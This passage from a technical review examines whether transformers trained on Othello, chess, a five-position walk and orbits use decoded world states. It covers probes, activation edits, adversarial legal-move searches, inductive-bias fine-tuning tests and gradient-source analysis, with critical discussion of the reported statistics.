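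The model doesn't always keep two boards. A list of moves that is legal in both classic Othello and DelFlank almost always comes from classic Othello once it is more than a few moves long. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games to be legal in classic Othello at move 10. On lists legal in both games, a layer-5 probe read the classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the model towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%, but a similar push at layer 5 had essentially no effect on the model's moves. The model apparently treats such lists as classic Othello early on and doesn't compute the DelFlank board accurately.

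### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen edited the activations of chess models trained on human games. He found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the activations. He left the text of the game unchanged and sampled five moves from the edited model. Over 5,000 positions, the share of moves that would be legal with the piece gone rose from 40.5% to 92.0% in the 16-layer model and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the 8-layer model.

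These figures alone don't prove that the edit changed a board. The score without the edit is low mostly because the model still moves the deleted piece, so an edit that only suppressed moves from C2 would also raise it. But the edited model also began to move other pieces onto the vacated square. The edited 16-layer model made 14.6% of its moves illegally by the original board, but only 8.0% illegally by the edited one. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only if the piece was gone, which suppressing moves from C2 can't explain.

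As a side effect, Karvonen's edits also made the positions of other pawns less distinct. They are still good evidence that predictions can depend on a decoded board even in a model trained on human play. Karvonen reports that similar edits had worked poorly in an Othello model trained on human games, and he suspected that its much smaller training set was the reason.

### Leading chess models into illegal moves

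Balogh and Jelasity reached a different conclusion about chess. They trained 24 models, one for each combination of six data sets and four training objectives. Each model has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Three of the data sets contain random legal games. The other three contain half a million high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which the chess program Stockfish plays White, and 16 million human games from Lichess.

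One objective is ordinary next-token prediction. Another trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the pieces that can legally move, and then over the chosen piece's legal destinations. This lets the model distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones, which models usually can't do. The other two objectives each add a linear board probe to one of these and train it together with the model.

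In the test, an adversary plays White and makes only legal moves, while the model plays Black and always makes its most probable move. The adversary succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. No probability threshold is needed. Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways of choosing White's moves:

- a random legal move;
- the legal move that the model itself finds most probable;
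- the legal move that it finds least probable, as in the adversarial detours for taxi routes;
- the move after which the board probe has the largest error;
- the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

The last method searches directly for the model's mistakes. If $M(b \mid s\,a)$ is the probability of reply $b$ after the moves $s$ and White's move $a$, it chooses

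$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \text{ legal}} \; \max_{b \text{ illegal}} \; M(b \mid s\,a).$$

Each method played 1,000 games against each model, starting from ten-move openings in that model's training data. The next table shows the share of games in which the adversary succeeded. The search results come from a variant that adds up the probabilities of illegal replies instead of taking the largest. "Even" refers to the objective that spreads probability over all legal choices.

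| Training games | Legal moves on ordinary test games, next-token | Random moves, next-token | Search, next-token | Random moves, even | Search, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
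| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

The 12 models trained on the three largest data sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. A model that makes legal moves 99.85% of the time will make at least one illegal move in about 10% of games in which it plays 70 moves. This is close to the Lichess model's failure rate against random moves. The search raises the Lichess model's failure rate to nearly half, so the adversary finds positions where the model is much weaker than average.

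Some other failures have less to do with the board. Many models, especially those trained with the even objective, broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. These models use the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, so the vectors for positions beyond the training games are untrained. Length explains only part of the failures. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 more models with the LLaMA design. These made most of their errors before move 150, and the search still succeeded against the Lichess next-token model in 65.9% of games.

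Wrongly predicting the end of a game also counts as a failure. When the opponent played the moves that the Lichess next-token model rated most likely, 21.2% of games ended in this failure and only 3.0% in an illegal move. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules end them, usually because a player resigns, so some of these predictions may be reasonable guesses about when human players stop.

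Unfamiliar openings made the Lichess next-token model much less reliable. The table shows how often each method succeeded after openings from the training data and after random legal openings. The search here is the original version, which looks for the most probable illegal reply.

| White's moves | Training openings | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
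| Most probable | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Least probable | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Worst for the probe | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Search for illegal replies | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model seemed sound mainly because it steered games back towards familiar positions. A model that had learned the rules in general would not do so much worse after a random opening.

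### Does the decoded chess board affect the moves?

Balogh and Jelasity claim that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their models, but their evidence is indirect because they did not edit any activations.

One piece of evidence is that misleading the probe rarely misleads the model. Choosing White's moves to maximise the probe's error made the probe less accurate, but was often a weaker attack than playing at random. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for random moves. However, this attack maximises the total error over all 64 squares, while the model needs only one legal move, so many of the errors may be on squares that don't affect that move. In Othello, Rofin and colleagues found that probes read such squares less accurately than squares that do.

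Training the probe together with the model didn't help much either. For the Lichess next-token model, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 96.98% of squares to almost exactly 100%, but the share of legal moves on ordinary games stayed at about 99.8%. So a nearly perfect board in the activations doesn't guarantee better moves. But the probe reads only the last layer, and no later layer can use a board that becomes readable there.

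Balogh and Jelasity then compared gradients. For the last-layer vector $x$, they computed

$$g_B = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_B, \qquad g_{NT} = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{NT},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the probe's loss and $\mathcal{L}_{NT}$ is the loss of the next-token prediction. Each gradient points in the direction in which a small change to $x$ would increase that loss fastest. The average cosine similarity between the two was between 0 and 0.034 across the 24 models, so they were nearly orthogonal. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the representation.

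This inference is weak because nearly all pairs of directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost orthogonal. The cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ in size. The result is also weak evidence about earlier layers. If a model worked out the board in layer 6 and used it to find legal moves in layers 7 to 12, the board and the moves could still lie in orthogonal directions in the final layer.

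The most direct evidence comes from the illegal moves that the models made when White played to mislead the probe. Balogh and Jelasity checked whether these moves were legal on the board that the probe decoded. For the three largest data sets, only 2% to 19% were legal on that board. (One sentence in the paper calls these figures the share that were *illegal*, but the table's caption calls them the share that were legal, and only the caption fits the paper's conclusion.) In 22 of the 24 models, most of the illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so errors in that board usually don't explain them.

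But the model could still have used the board and applied the rules badly. The most common errors in every model included attempts to move a piece that couldn't move, for example because it was blocked or because the player had to answer a check. A model can make this mistake even if it represents every piece in the right place. Only attempts to move a piece that isn't there or belongs to the opponent clearly indicate that the model represents the board wrongly.

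### Why the chess and Othello results differ

The difference in layers probably explains much of the conflict. Karvonen also edited his 8-layer chess model one layer at a time. The share of moves legal on the edited board peaked at 85.5% when he edited a middle layer, but was only 42.5% when he edited the last layer, compared with 41.0% without any edit. If he had tested only the last layer, he would have found almost no sign that the decoded board affects the model's moves, although editing the middle layers clearly changes them.

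Two other experiments support this explanation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. Replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer in the middle layers, where a probe could read little about the count from them, but not in the final layer, where a probe could read the count. Chawla and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a model on two versions of Othello with the same rules but different tokens for the squares. Rotating the activations from one version's code into the other's worked at layers 1 to 7 throughout the game. At layer 8 it worked at first but got worse as the game went on, because no later layer could continue the computation in the new code.

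By the last layer, a model may also have dropped distinctions that it doesn't need to predict the next token. Balogh and Jelasity labeled pieces by color rather than by whether they belonged to the player to move. Labeling by color made the board harder for a linear probe to read in Othello, and it may have done the same in their experiment.

Also, editing experiments average their scores over many positions, while adversarial experiments search for the positions where a model does worst. A model could use its board in nearly every position and still fail in the few that the search finds. So Balogh and Jelasity's results are strong evidence that their models haven't learned the rules of chess reliably, but much weaker evidence that the models ignore their boards.

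### Steering a model and finding what it normally uses

A successful edit shows that a direction can steer the model's predictions, but not that the model relies on that direction when nobody edits it. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of Othello games, from about move 30, the correct legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may therefore have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Edits to its representation of the board still worked at this stage of the game, reducing the average error from 1.99 to 0.11.

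Removing information is a better test of whether a model normally uses it. When Chawla and colleagues disabled the path that separates classic Othello from NoMidFlip, the model's total probability for legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but its probability for moves legal only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. The model therefore relies on this path, but mostly in the few positions where the difference between the games matters, so an average over all positions would have made the path look almost unimportant.

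A probe's direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested this in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by splitting its activations into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe mainly disturbed the probe's reading and changed the output in 6% of cases, compared with 1% for random features. The probe's weights alone were not enough to tell the two groups apart.

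Looking only at the model's top choice can also hide an effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. The model's score for one answer is always 0, and its score for the other is −2 in state 0 and −1 in state 1. The model always chooses the first answer, but the probability of the second is 12% in state 0 and 27% in state 1. The chess attacks test only the top move, so they would miss a difference like this.

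Whether a model uses a quantity can greatly affect its accuracy when conditions change. *The Objective Decides* (2026) compared twelve models of a system in which a quantity stays constant over time. A probe could read the quantity in all twelve. Under new conditions, the models whose predictions depended on it were 100% accurate, while those that relied on a shortcut were 14% accurate.

The Othello and chess edits above were all judged by the next move alone. This can't show whether an edit worked when the original and edited boards have the same legal next moves, because a successful edit should leave the next prediction unchanged. To test whether a model uses the difference between such boards, a researcher would have to keep the edit in place while the model reads further moves, since later positions can attend to earlier activations that still encode the original game.

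## Do the distinctions carry over when a model learns a new task?

Output tests, probes and edits all examine a model without training it further. But a model that distinguishes two boards when it predicts moves may ignore the difference when it learns something else, such as which player has more discs. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues introduced the inductive bias probe to test this. The researcher teaches the model small invented tasks by fine-tuning (further training on a small data set) and checks whether its predictions depend on the world state. Unlike other probes, this one doesn't read the model's activations.

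A few examples are consistent with many rules, so any learner must tend towards some rules over others when it predicts new cases. This tendency is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the structure of Othello should tend towards rules that depend on the board.

### Random labels for states

In each round of the test, the researcher gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences leading to the same state share a label. The researcher then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained model (the model after next-token training) on 100 labeled sequences and records the labels it predicts for other sequences. Vafa and colleagues ran 100 rounds for each model.

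They don't count how many labels the model gets right, because the examples can't determine the label of a state that none of them shows. Instead, they compare the model's predictions with each other. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and let $m_D(x)$ be the label that the model predicts for $x$ after fine-tuning on the data set $D$. The score for respecting state, $R$, depends on how often two sequences with the same state get the same label. The score for distinguishing state, $S$, depends on how often two sequences with different states get different labels:

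$$R = 2\,P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) - 1,$$

$$S = 2\,P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

$S$ includes a factor of 2 because the random labels of two states differ only half of the time, so even an ideal learner's predictions would differ only half of the time. Vafa and colleagues report scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They don't give the conversion from raw frequencies, but these formulas produce that scale and fit the published results.

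For a small invented case, take four of the walker's routes, two to position 2 and two to position 3. Suppose there are four rounds, one for each way to label the two positions, and the fine-tuned model makes these predictions:

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | "right" (2) | "right, stay" (2) | "right, right" (3) | "right, stay, right" (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
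| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only mistake is the last prediction in the second round. Each round has two pairs of routes to the same position, and the predictions agree in seven of the eight comparisons, so $R = 2 \times 7/8 - 1 = 0.75$. The predictions differ in six of the 16 comparisons between routes to different positions, so $S = 2 \times 6/16 = 0.75$.

Neither score means much alone. A model that always predicts 0 has a perfect $R$ of 1 but an $S$ of 0, while one that guesses at random has an $R$ of 0 and an $S$ of 1. The two scores add up to 1 for any learner that ignores the state, so a more useful measure is the margin, $R + S - 1$, which is 0 for such a learner and 1 for an ideal one. In the invented case it is 0.5. Vafa and colleagues don't report this margin, but it can be calculated from their scores.

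### The five-position line

Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network: an RNN, an LSTM, Mamba, Mamba-2 and a 12-layer transformer. The RNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models, a newer design that also does this. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned untrained copies of each network on the same random labels. Each table cell gives the untrained score first and the pretrained score second.

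| Network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.17 → 0.70 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.01 → 0.16 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.03 → 0.44 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.03 → 0.48 |

Most of the untrained networks had a margin close to 0, as expected, since they knew nothing about positions. Pretraining helped every network, but it helped the transformer much less than the others. After pretraining, the transformer always ranked a legal next move as most probable, but it gave the same label to two routes to the same position 74% of the time and to routes to two different positions 66% of the time.

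This is fairly strong evidence that the transformer doesn't readily use the walker's position in a new task. With 100 examples and five positions, each position appears about 15 to 23 times in the fine-tuning data, so a learner that tracked the position could score close to 1 on both measures. The networks did well when the line had two positions, but their scores fell as Vafa and colleagues lengthened it. The transformer consistently scored worst of the five networks, possibly because it can access all the earlier moves directly, while the others have to keep a running summary.

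### Othello and the untrained baseline

On Othello, pretraining has a less consistent effect.

| Network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 0.22 → 0.43 |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 0.12 → 0.17 |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 0.55 → 0.33 |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 0.23 → 0.41 |
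| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 0.36 → 0.35 |

The untrained RNN scores 0.990 for distinguishing state, but its low score for respecting state shows that its answers are close to random guesses. Near-random answers do not explain the untrained transformer's result as well, because pretraining left the transformer's score for respecting state unchanged while lowering its score for distinguishing state from 0.843 to 0.624. The pretrained transformer gives two different boards the same label 69% of the time, compared with 58% for the untrained one and 50% for an ideal learner.

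Vafa and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. But the untrained transformer has processed no Othello games, so it has no information about which discs a move flips. If it can reach a margin of 0.55 with 100 labels, a good score on this test doesn't require that information.

It probably does so well because of the choice of sequences. In randomly chosen games, two sequences that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by recognizing reordered moves. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that all consist of the same ten moves. However, they also tested every shorter beginning of these openings, giving 2,100 sequences of one to ten moves. Two of these sequences picked at random differ in length about 90% of the time. When they do, they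 lead to boards with different numbers of discs, and a network can tell them apart by the number of moves or by which squares are occupied.

It isn't clear whether the pretrained transformer's low score reflects how it represents the board. Pretraining may have made it less sensitive to simple differences, such as the number of moves, that an untrained network picks up easily and that happen to work well on this test. A test that compared only sequences of the same length with the same occupied squares would show whether pretraining helps with the part of the board that depends on flips.

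### States with the same legal next moves

Vafa and colleagues also looked at which states the models fail to separate. They suspected that a model trained to predict the next token would treat states alike if they belong to the same next-token class, meaning that they allow the same next tokens. To test this, they split the score for distinguishing state in two. If $q(x)$ is the next-token class of the state that $x$ leads to, then

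$$S_{\text{same}} = 2\,P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x'),\; q(x) = q(x')\big),$$

$$S_{\text{diff}} = 2\,P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x'),\; q(x) \neq q(x')\big).$$

Both scores compare only sequences with different states. On the line, $S_{\text{same}}$ covers pairs among positions 2, 3 and 4, while $S_{\text{diff}}$ covers every pair that includes an end of the line. If a model groups states by their legal next moves, $S_{\text{same}}$ should be lower than $S_{\text{diff}}$.

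| Pretrained network | Line, same class | Line, different classes | Othello, same class | Othello, different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

It is lower for every network in both worlds, and Vafa and colleagues report that all the gaps are statistically significant. A model fine-tuned to label one board tends to give the same label to other boards with the same legal moves. Rofin and colleagues attribute this grouping to the part of the training signal that comes directly from the next move.

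In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba model, pretrained on a million Othello games, to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but its predicted board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. In the example they show, the predicted board has several errors but exactly the right legal moves. They describe this as recovering "enough of" the board to work out the next move. Some of this would happen by chance, since many discs don't affect the legal moves. Measuring how much would require putting the same number of errors on random squares of the true boards and checking how often the legal moves stayed the same.

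The grouping explains little of the low overall scores, which come mostly from the models failing to separate states with different legal moves. The Othello transformer's total score for distinguishing state is 0.624, and its score for boards with different legal moves is 0.625, so boards in the same class can make up only about 1% of the comparisons. If the model separated those boards perfectly, its total would rise by less than 0.01. On the line, about 40% of the pairs of different positions belong to the same class, but even if the transformer separated them as well as the others, its score would rise only from 0.677 to 0.710.

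States in the same class may also be similar in ways other than their legal moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are next to each other, so pairs within this class are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs from different classes are 2.2 steps apart. A network that gave nearby positions similar labels would show the same gap even if it represented nothing about legal moves. Othello boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike than other boards. The split scores are only for pretrained networks, so they don't measure how much of the gap comes from pretraining. The result is good evidence that the fine-tuned models blur states in the same class more than states in different classes, and weaker evidence that the shared legal moves are the reason.

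### Are random labels a fair test?

The argument for random labels is that they cover every possible rule based on the state. With a single rule, such as who has more discs, a model could do well just because that rule happens to suit it. A low score for respecting state is also hard to attribute to the labels, because a learner that bases its answers on the state should give the same answer after two routes to the same state, whatever the labels are.

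A low score for distinguishing state is easier to excuse, because 100 examples don't show every Othello board. Consider a learner that always knows the exact board, remembers every label it has seen, and answers 0 for any board it hasn't seen. It gives two unseen boards the same label every time. If a share $u$ of the test sequences lead to unseen boards, its score is about

$$S \approx 1 - u^2.$$

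This learner would score 0.94 if a quarter of the sequences led to unseen boards and 0.75 if half did, even though it never confuses two boards. In practice, the pretrained transformer's score for distinguishing state rose with the number of examples, from 0.363 with 10 to 0.624 with 100 and 0.853 with 500. Over the same range, its score for respecting state fell from 0.862 to 0.578, which missing examples can't explain. Fine-tuning for longer on the same 100 examples made little difference, with the two scores at 0.714 and 0.629 after 500 steps instead of 100.

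Random labels also penalize a learner for giving similar boards the same label, which is usually sensible. Two boards that differ in one disc nearly always have the same answer to questions such as who is ahead, but their random labels match only half of the time. The general version of the test can allow for this because it lets researchers restrict the tasks to labels that vary smoothly with the state, and it compares the model with an "oracle" that learns the same tasks directly from the true state. The experiments on the line and Othello allowed any labeling and assumed that an ideal learner would score 1. Fine-tuning a network that receives the true board as its input, on the same 100 labels, would give a more realistic ceiling.

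Vafa and colleagues also checked whether their scores predict success on meaningful tasks. They fine-tuned the Othello networks to predict three properties of the board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge. Pretraining improved the accuracy of all five networks on all three tasks. The transformer improved from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. So what the transformer learned from predicting moves carries over to tasks that depend on the board, even though pretraining lowered its margin on random labels.

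They summarize each network's two scores as the ratio $R/(1-S)$ and report that it correlates strongly with performance on these tasks, with values between 0.46 and 0.97. They conclude that models with better scores transfer better, but they give the correlations without a sign. Calculating the correlations with prediction loss from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives nearly the same values, but a higher ratio goes with a higher loss, which means worse performance. Much of this correlation is due to the untrained RNN, whose nearly random answers give it a ratio of 22.8, while no other network exceeds 5. Among the five pretrained networks, the RNN has the largest margin and the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. The Othello results therefore don't support using the scores to predict how well a model will learn a real task.

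### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When they fine-tuned the transformer on simple functions of these quantities, its predictions followed the state poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. When they gave a simple learner the true state instead, the same program found Newton's law every time.

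*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this failure to how the orbits were tokenized. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting vector, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear readout of the coordinate from these vectors reached an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues then trained models on a simplified problem with continuous coordinates. With only the two most recent positions as context, a linear probe recovered the gravitational force from a model's activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probe recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The models with more context also predicted the orbits more accurately.

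In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a world can have more than one good model, so a transformer that fails a test for Newton's laws may have learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses instead. This is a fair objection to the orbit experiment, because a function that is simple in terms of forces or velocities can be complicated in terms of ellipses. But the new evidence comes from probes, and Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unknown whether their models would use either description in a new task. The objection is weaker for the line and Othello, because the scores there depend only on whether two sequences lead to the same state, not on how the model represents that state.

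### Why an Othello model can pass one test and fail the other

The Othello model trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' 2024 distinction test almost perfectly, but their 2025 Othello transformer scored only 0.624 for distinguishing state. The two results come from different networks. The tests also used different sequences, with the 2024 test using boards from random games of the same length and the 2025 test using short openings, mostly of different lengths.

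The same network could score very differently on the distinction test and the inductive bias probe, even with the same sequences. The distinction test examines predictions the model learned to make over millions of games, while the probe examines what the model does with new labels after 100 examples. A small difference in the activations may be enough for the distinction test but have little influence on fine-tuning.

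In a simplified example, suppose a model's final vectors for two boards are $(3, 0.5)$ and $(3, -0.5)$. An output step that uses the second number can separate the boards perfectly. Suppose a researcher then trains a new linear readout, starting from zero, on examples that include the first board but not the second. A training step on a board with vector $h$ changes the score of a board with vector $h'$ in proportion to $h \cdot h'$, which is $9 + 0.25 = 9.25$ for the first board and $9 - 0.25 = 8.75$ for the second. The second board's score therefore moves 95% as far as the first's, and both boards end up with the same label. Real fine-tuning is more complicated because it can also change the activations, but a new label trained on one board can still be applied to another that the model distinguishes from it.

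So a low score for distinguishing state doesn't show that a model has merged two boards. A model with a high score on the distinction test may still fail to treat two boards as different in a new task. The near-perfect 2024 score is also weak evidence about pairs of boards with the same legal moves, since such pairs are probably rare in a random sample.

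## Why would next-token training keep distinctions that the next token does not need?

Probes can read the colours of Othello discs even when those discs have no effect on the next move, though less accurately than when they do. Rofin and colleagues explain both facts by tracing where the training signal comes from.

### Three sources of training signal

During training, every position in a sequence has its own loss, which measures how bad the next-token prediction there was, and the parameters change in small steps that reduce the total. Take the residual-stream vector at position $i$ after some layer, and suppose that it could encode the colour of the disc on E6. Rofin and colleagues identify three ways in which the losses can teach the network to encode it there:

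- Direct learning: knowing the colour improves the prediction at position $i$ itself.
- Pre-caching: knowing the colour improves a prediction at a later position, which gets it from position $i$ through attention.
- Circuit sharing: the colour is useful somewhere else in the sequence, and the weights that learn to compute it there also run at position $i$, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

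To separate the three, they calculate how the loss depends on the parameters twice, once normally and once while treating the vector at position $i$ as a constant. If $L_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and "sg" (stop-gradient) marks the second calculation, the three parts of the gradient are

$$\begin{aligned}
G_{\text{direct}} &= \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}},\\
G_{\text{pre-cached}} &= \sum_{j>i} \left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right),\\
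G_{\text{shared}} &= \sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The three add up to the ordinary gradient because the stop-gradient terms cancel, so the division leaves nothing out. Positions before $i$ don't appear in the second line because they can't attend to position $i$.

The next step is to measure how much each part contributed to a particular feature. Rofin and colleagues train a network, fit a linear probe with direction $w$ to the finished network, and then repeat the whole training run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At each step they compare the feature's current value with its value in the finished network:

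$$R = \tfrac12 \left(w \cdot r_{\text{now}} - w \cdot r_{\text{final}}\right)^2.$$

The influence of a part $G$ is $\nabla R \cdot G$, which is positive if a training step based on that part alone would bring the feature closer to its final value. The part's total influence is the sum of these values over the whole run, adjusted for the optimizer.

### Toy tasks with parts of the signal removed

Rofin and colleagues first tested the idea on two small tasks in which they could remove parts of the signal. Each sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. In the Majority task, the next ten tokens are drawn from whichever tokens were most frequent in the first part. In Conditioned Majority, they are drawn from the tokens that most often came right after "A". Because the first ten tokens are random, neither the running count nor the fact that the previous token was "A" helps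 predict the next token during that part.

To remove pre-caching, they used myopic training, which blocks the gradient from each loss to the activations at earlier positions. To remove sharing between the two parts of the sequence, they used one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. The table shows the accuracy of two-layer transformers on the first token after the random part.

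| Task | Ordinary training | No sharing | No pre-caching | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Majority needs only one attention step, which can count the tokens when the answer is due. Conditioned Majority needs two, because the first layer has to mark each token that follows an "A" before the second can count the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help with the prediction at the position where the network makes it, so training without pre-caching does not reinforce it, and accuracy falls to 0.76.

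Probe results were similar. In both tasks, the features were hardest to read during the random part when both pre-caching and sharing were missing, and restoring either made them easier to read.

### Discs that don't affect the next move

Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random Othello games. They counted a disc as useful at a given moment if flipping it would change which moves were legal, and as useless otherwise. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the signal influences the way the network represents the discs.

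| Part of the signal | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless discs, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as expected if their colours don't help predict the next move. The other two parts are positive, and sharing seems to be the larger. A disc that doesn't affect this move may well affect another, and the same weights compute its colour in both cases. Useful discs also get a direct signal, which explains why probes read them better.

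The test for usefulness can mislabel some useful discs as useless. A move can be legal because it outflanks discs in two directions. Flipping a disc in one of the two lines leaves the move legal, so the test may label the discs in both lines useless, although a model that ignored both lines would get the move wrong. Some of the "useless" discs should therefore receive a direct signal, and the true contrast between the two groups may be larger than the table shows.

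The study's more serious limits are that its Othello results come from one training run and that it measured influences for only the 16 central squares and every fourth move. The influences also varied a lot over the course of the game. An Othello model trained without pre-caching supports the explanation, since probes could read much less of the board from it. But that model also predicted moves less accurately, and its training was unstable, so the loss of board information wasn't limited to useless discs.

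Rofin and colleagues also found pre-caching in models of ordinary text. Small transformers trained on simple children's stories had a loss of 3.29 without it and 2.53 with it. Pre-caching made little difference to how well probes could read parts of speech, which came mostly from the direct signal. It mattered more in the middle layers for a feature that tracks a token's position in the story.

Retraining a large model to measure influence is too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, they instead removed one feature at one position and measured how much each later prediction changed. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$, the ratio

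$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

compares the effect on more distant tokens with the effect on the very next one. Among 14,565 features, $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features with extreme values in either direction were more likely than others to concern code, mathematics or the formal structure of text. A test that looked only at the next token would miss nearly all of the effect of a feature with a very high $Q$.

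### Belief states and the whole future

The work of Shai and colleagues on belief states starts from the information an ideal predictor needs. If a network discards a difference between two histories that matters only for later tokens, it will eventually predict worse than it could have. A recurrent network must therefore keep the difference in its internal state to predict optimally. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, so experiments are needed to show whether it stores the difference at each position.

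The Random-Random-XOR process is a good test case. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose an observer knows that the latest bit was the first in a group of three. Whether that bit was 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the third. However, "00" can follow a first bit of 0 but not 1, so it is a distinguishing continuation. There are more belief states for observers who are unsure where the groups begin. The process has 36 belief states in total, and many of them give the same prediction for the next token.

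Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers in its residual stream on this process. They ran it on all possible inputs, calculated the correct belief state $b$ for each one, and used linear regression to predict $b$ from the activations $a$:

$$\min_{W,c} \sum_n \lVert b_n - (W a_n + c) \rVert^2.$$

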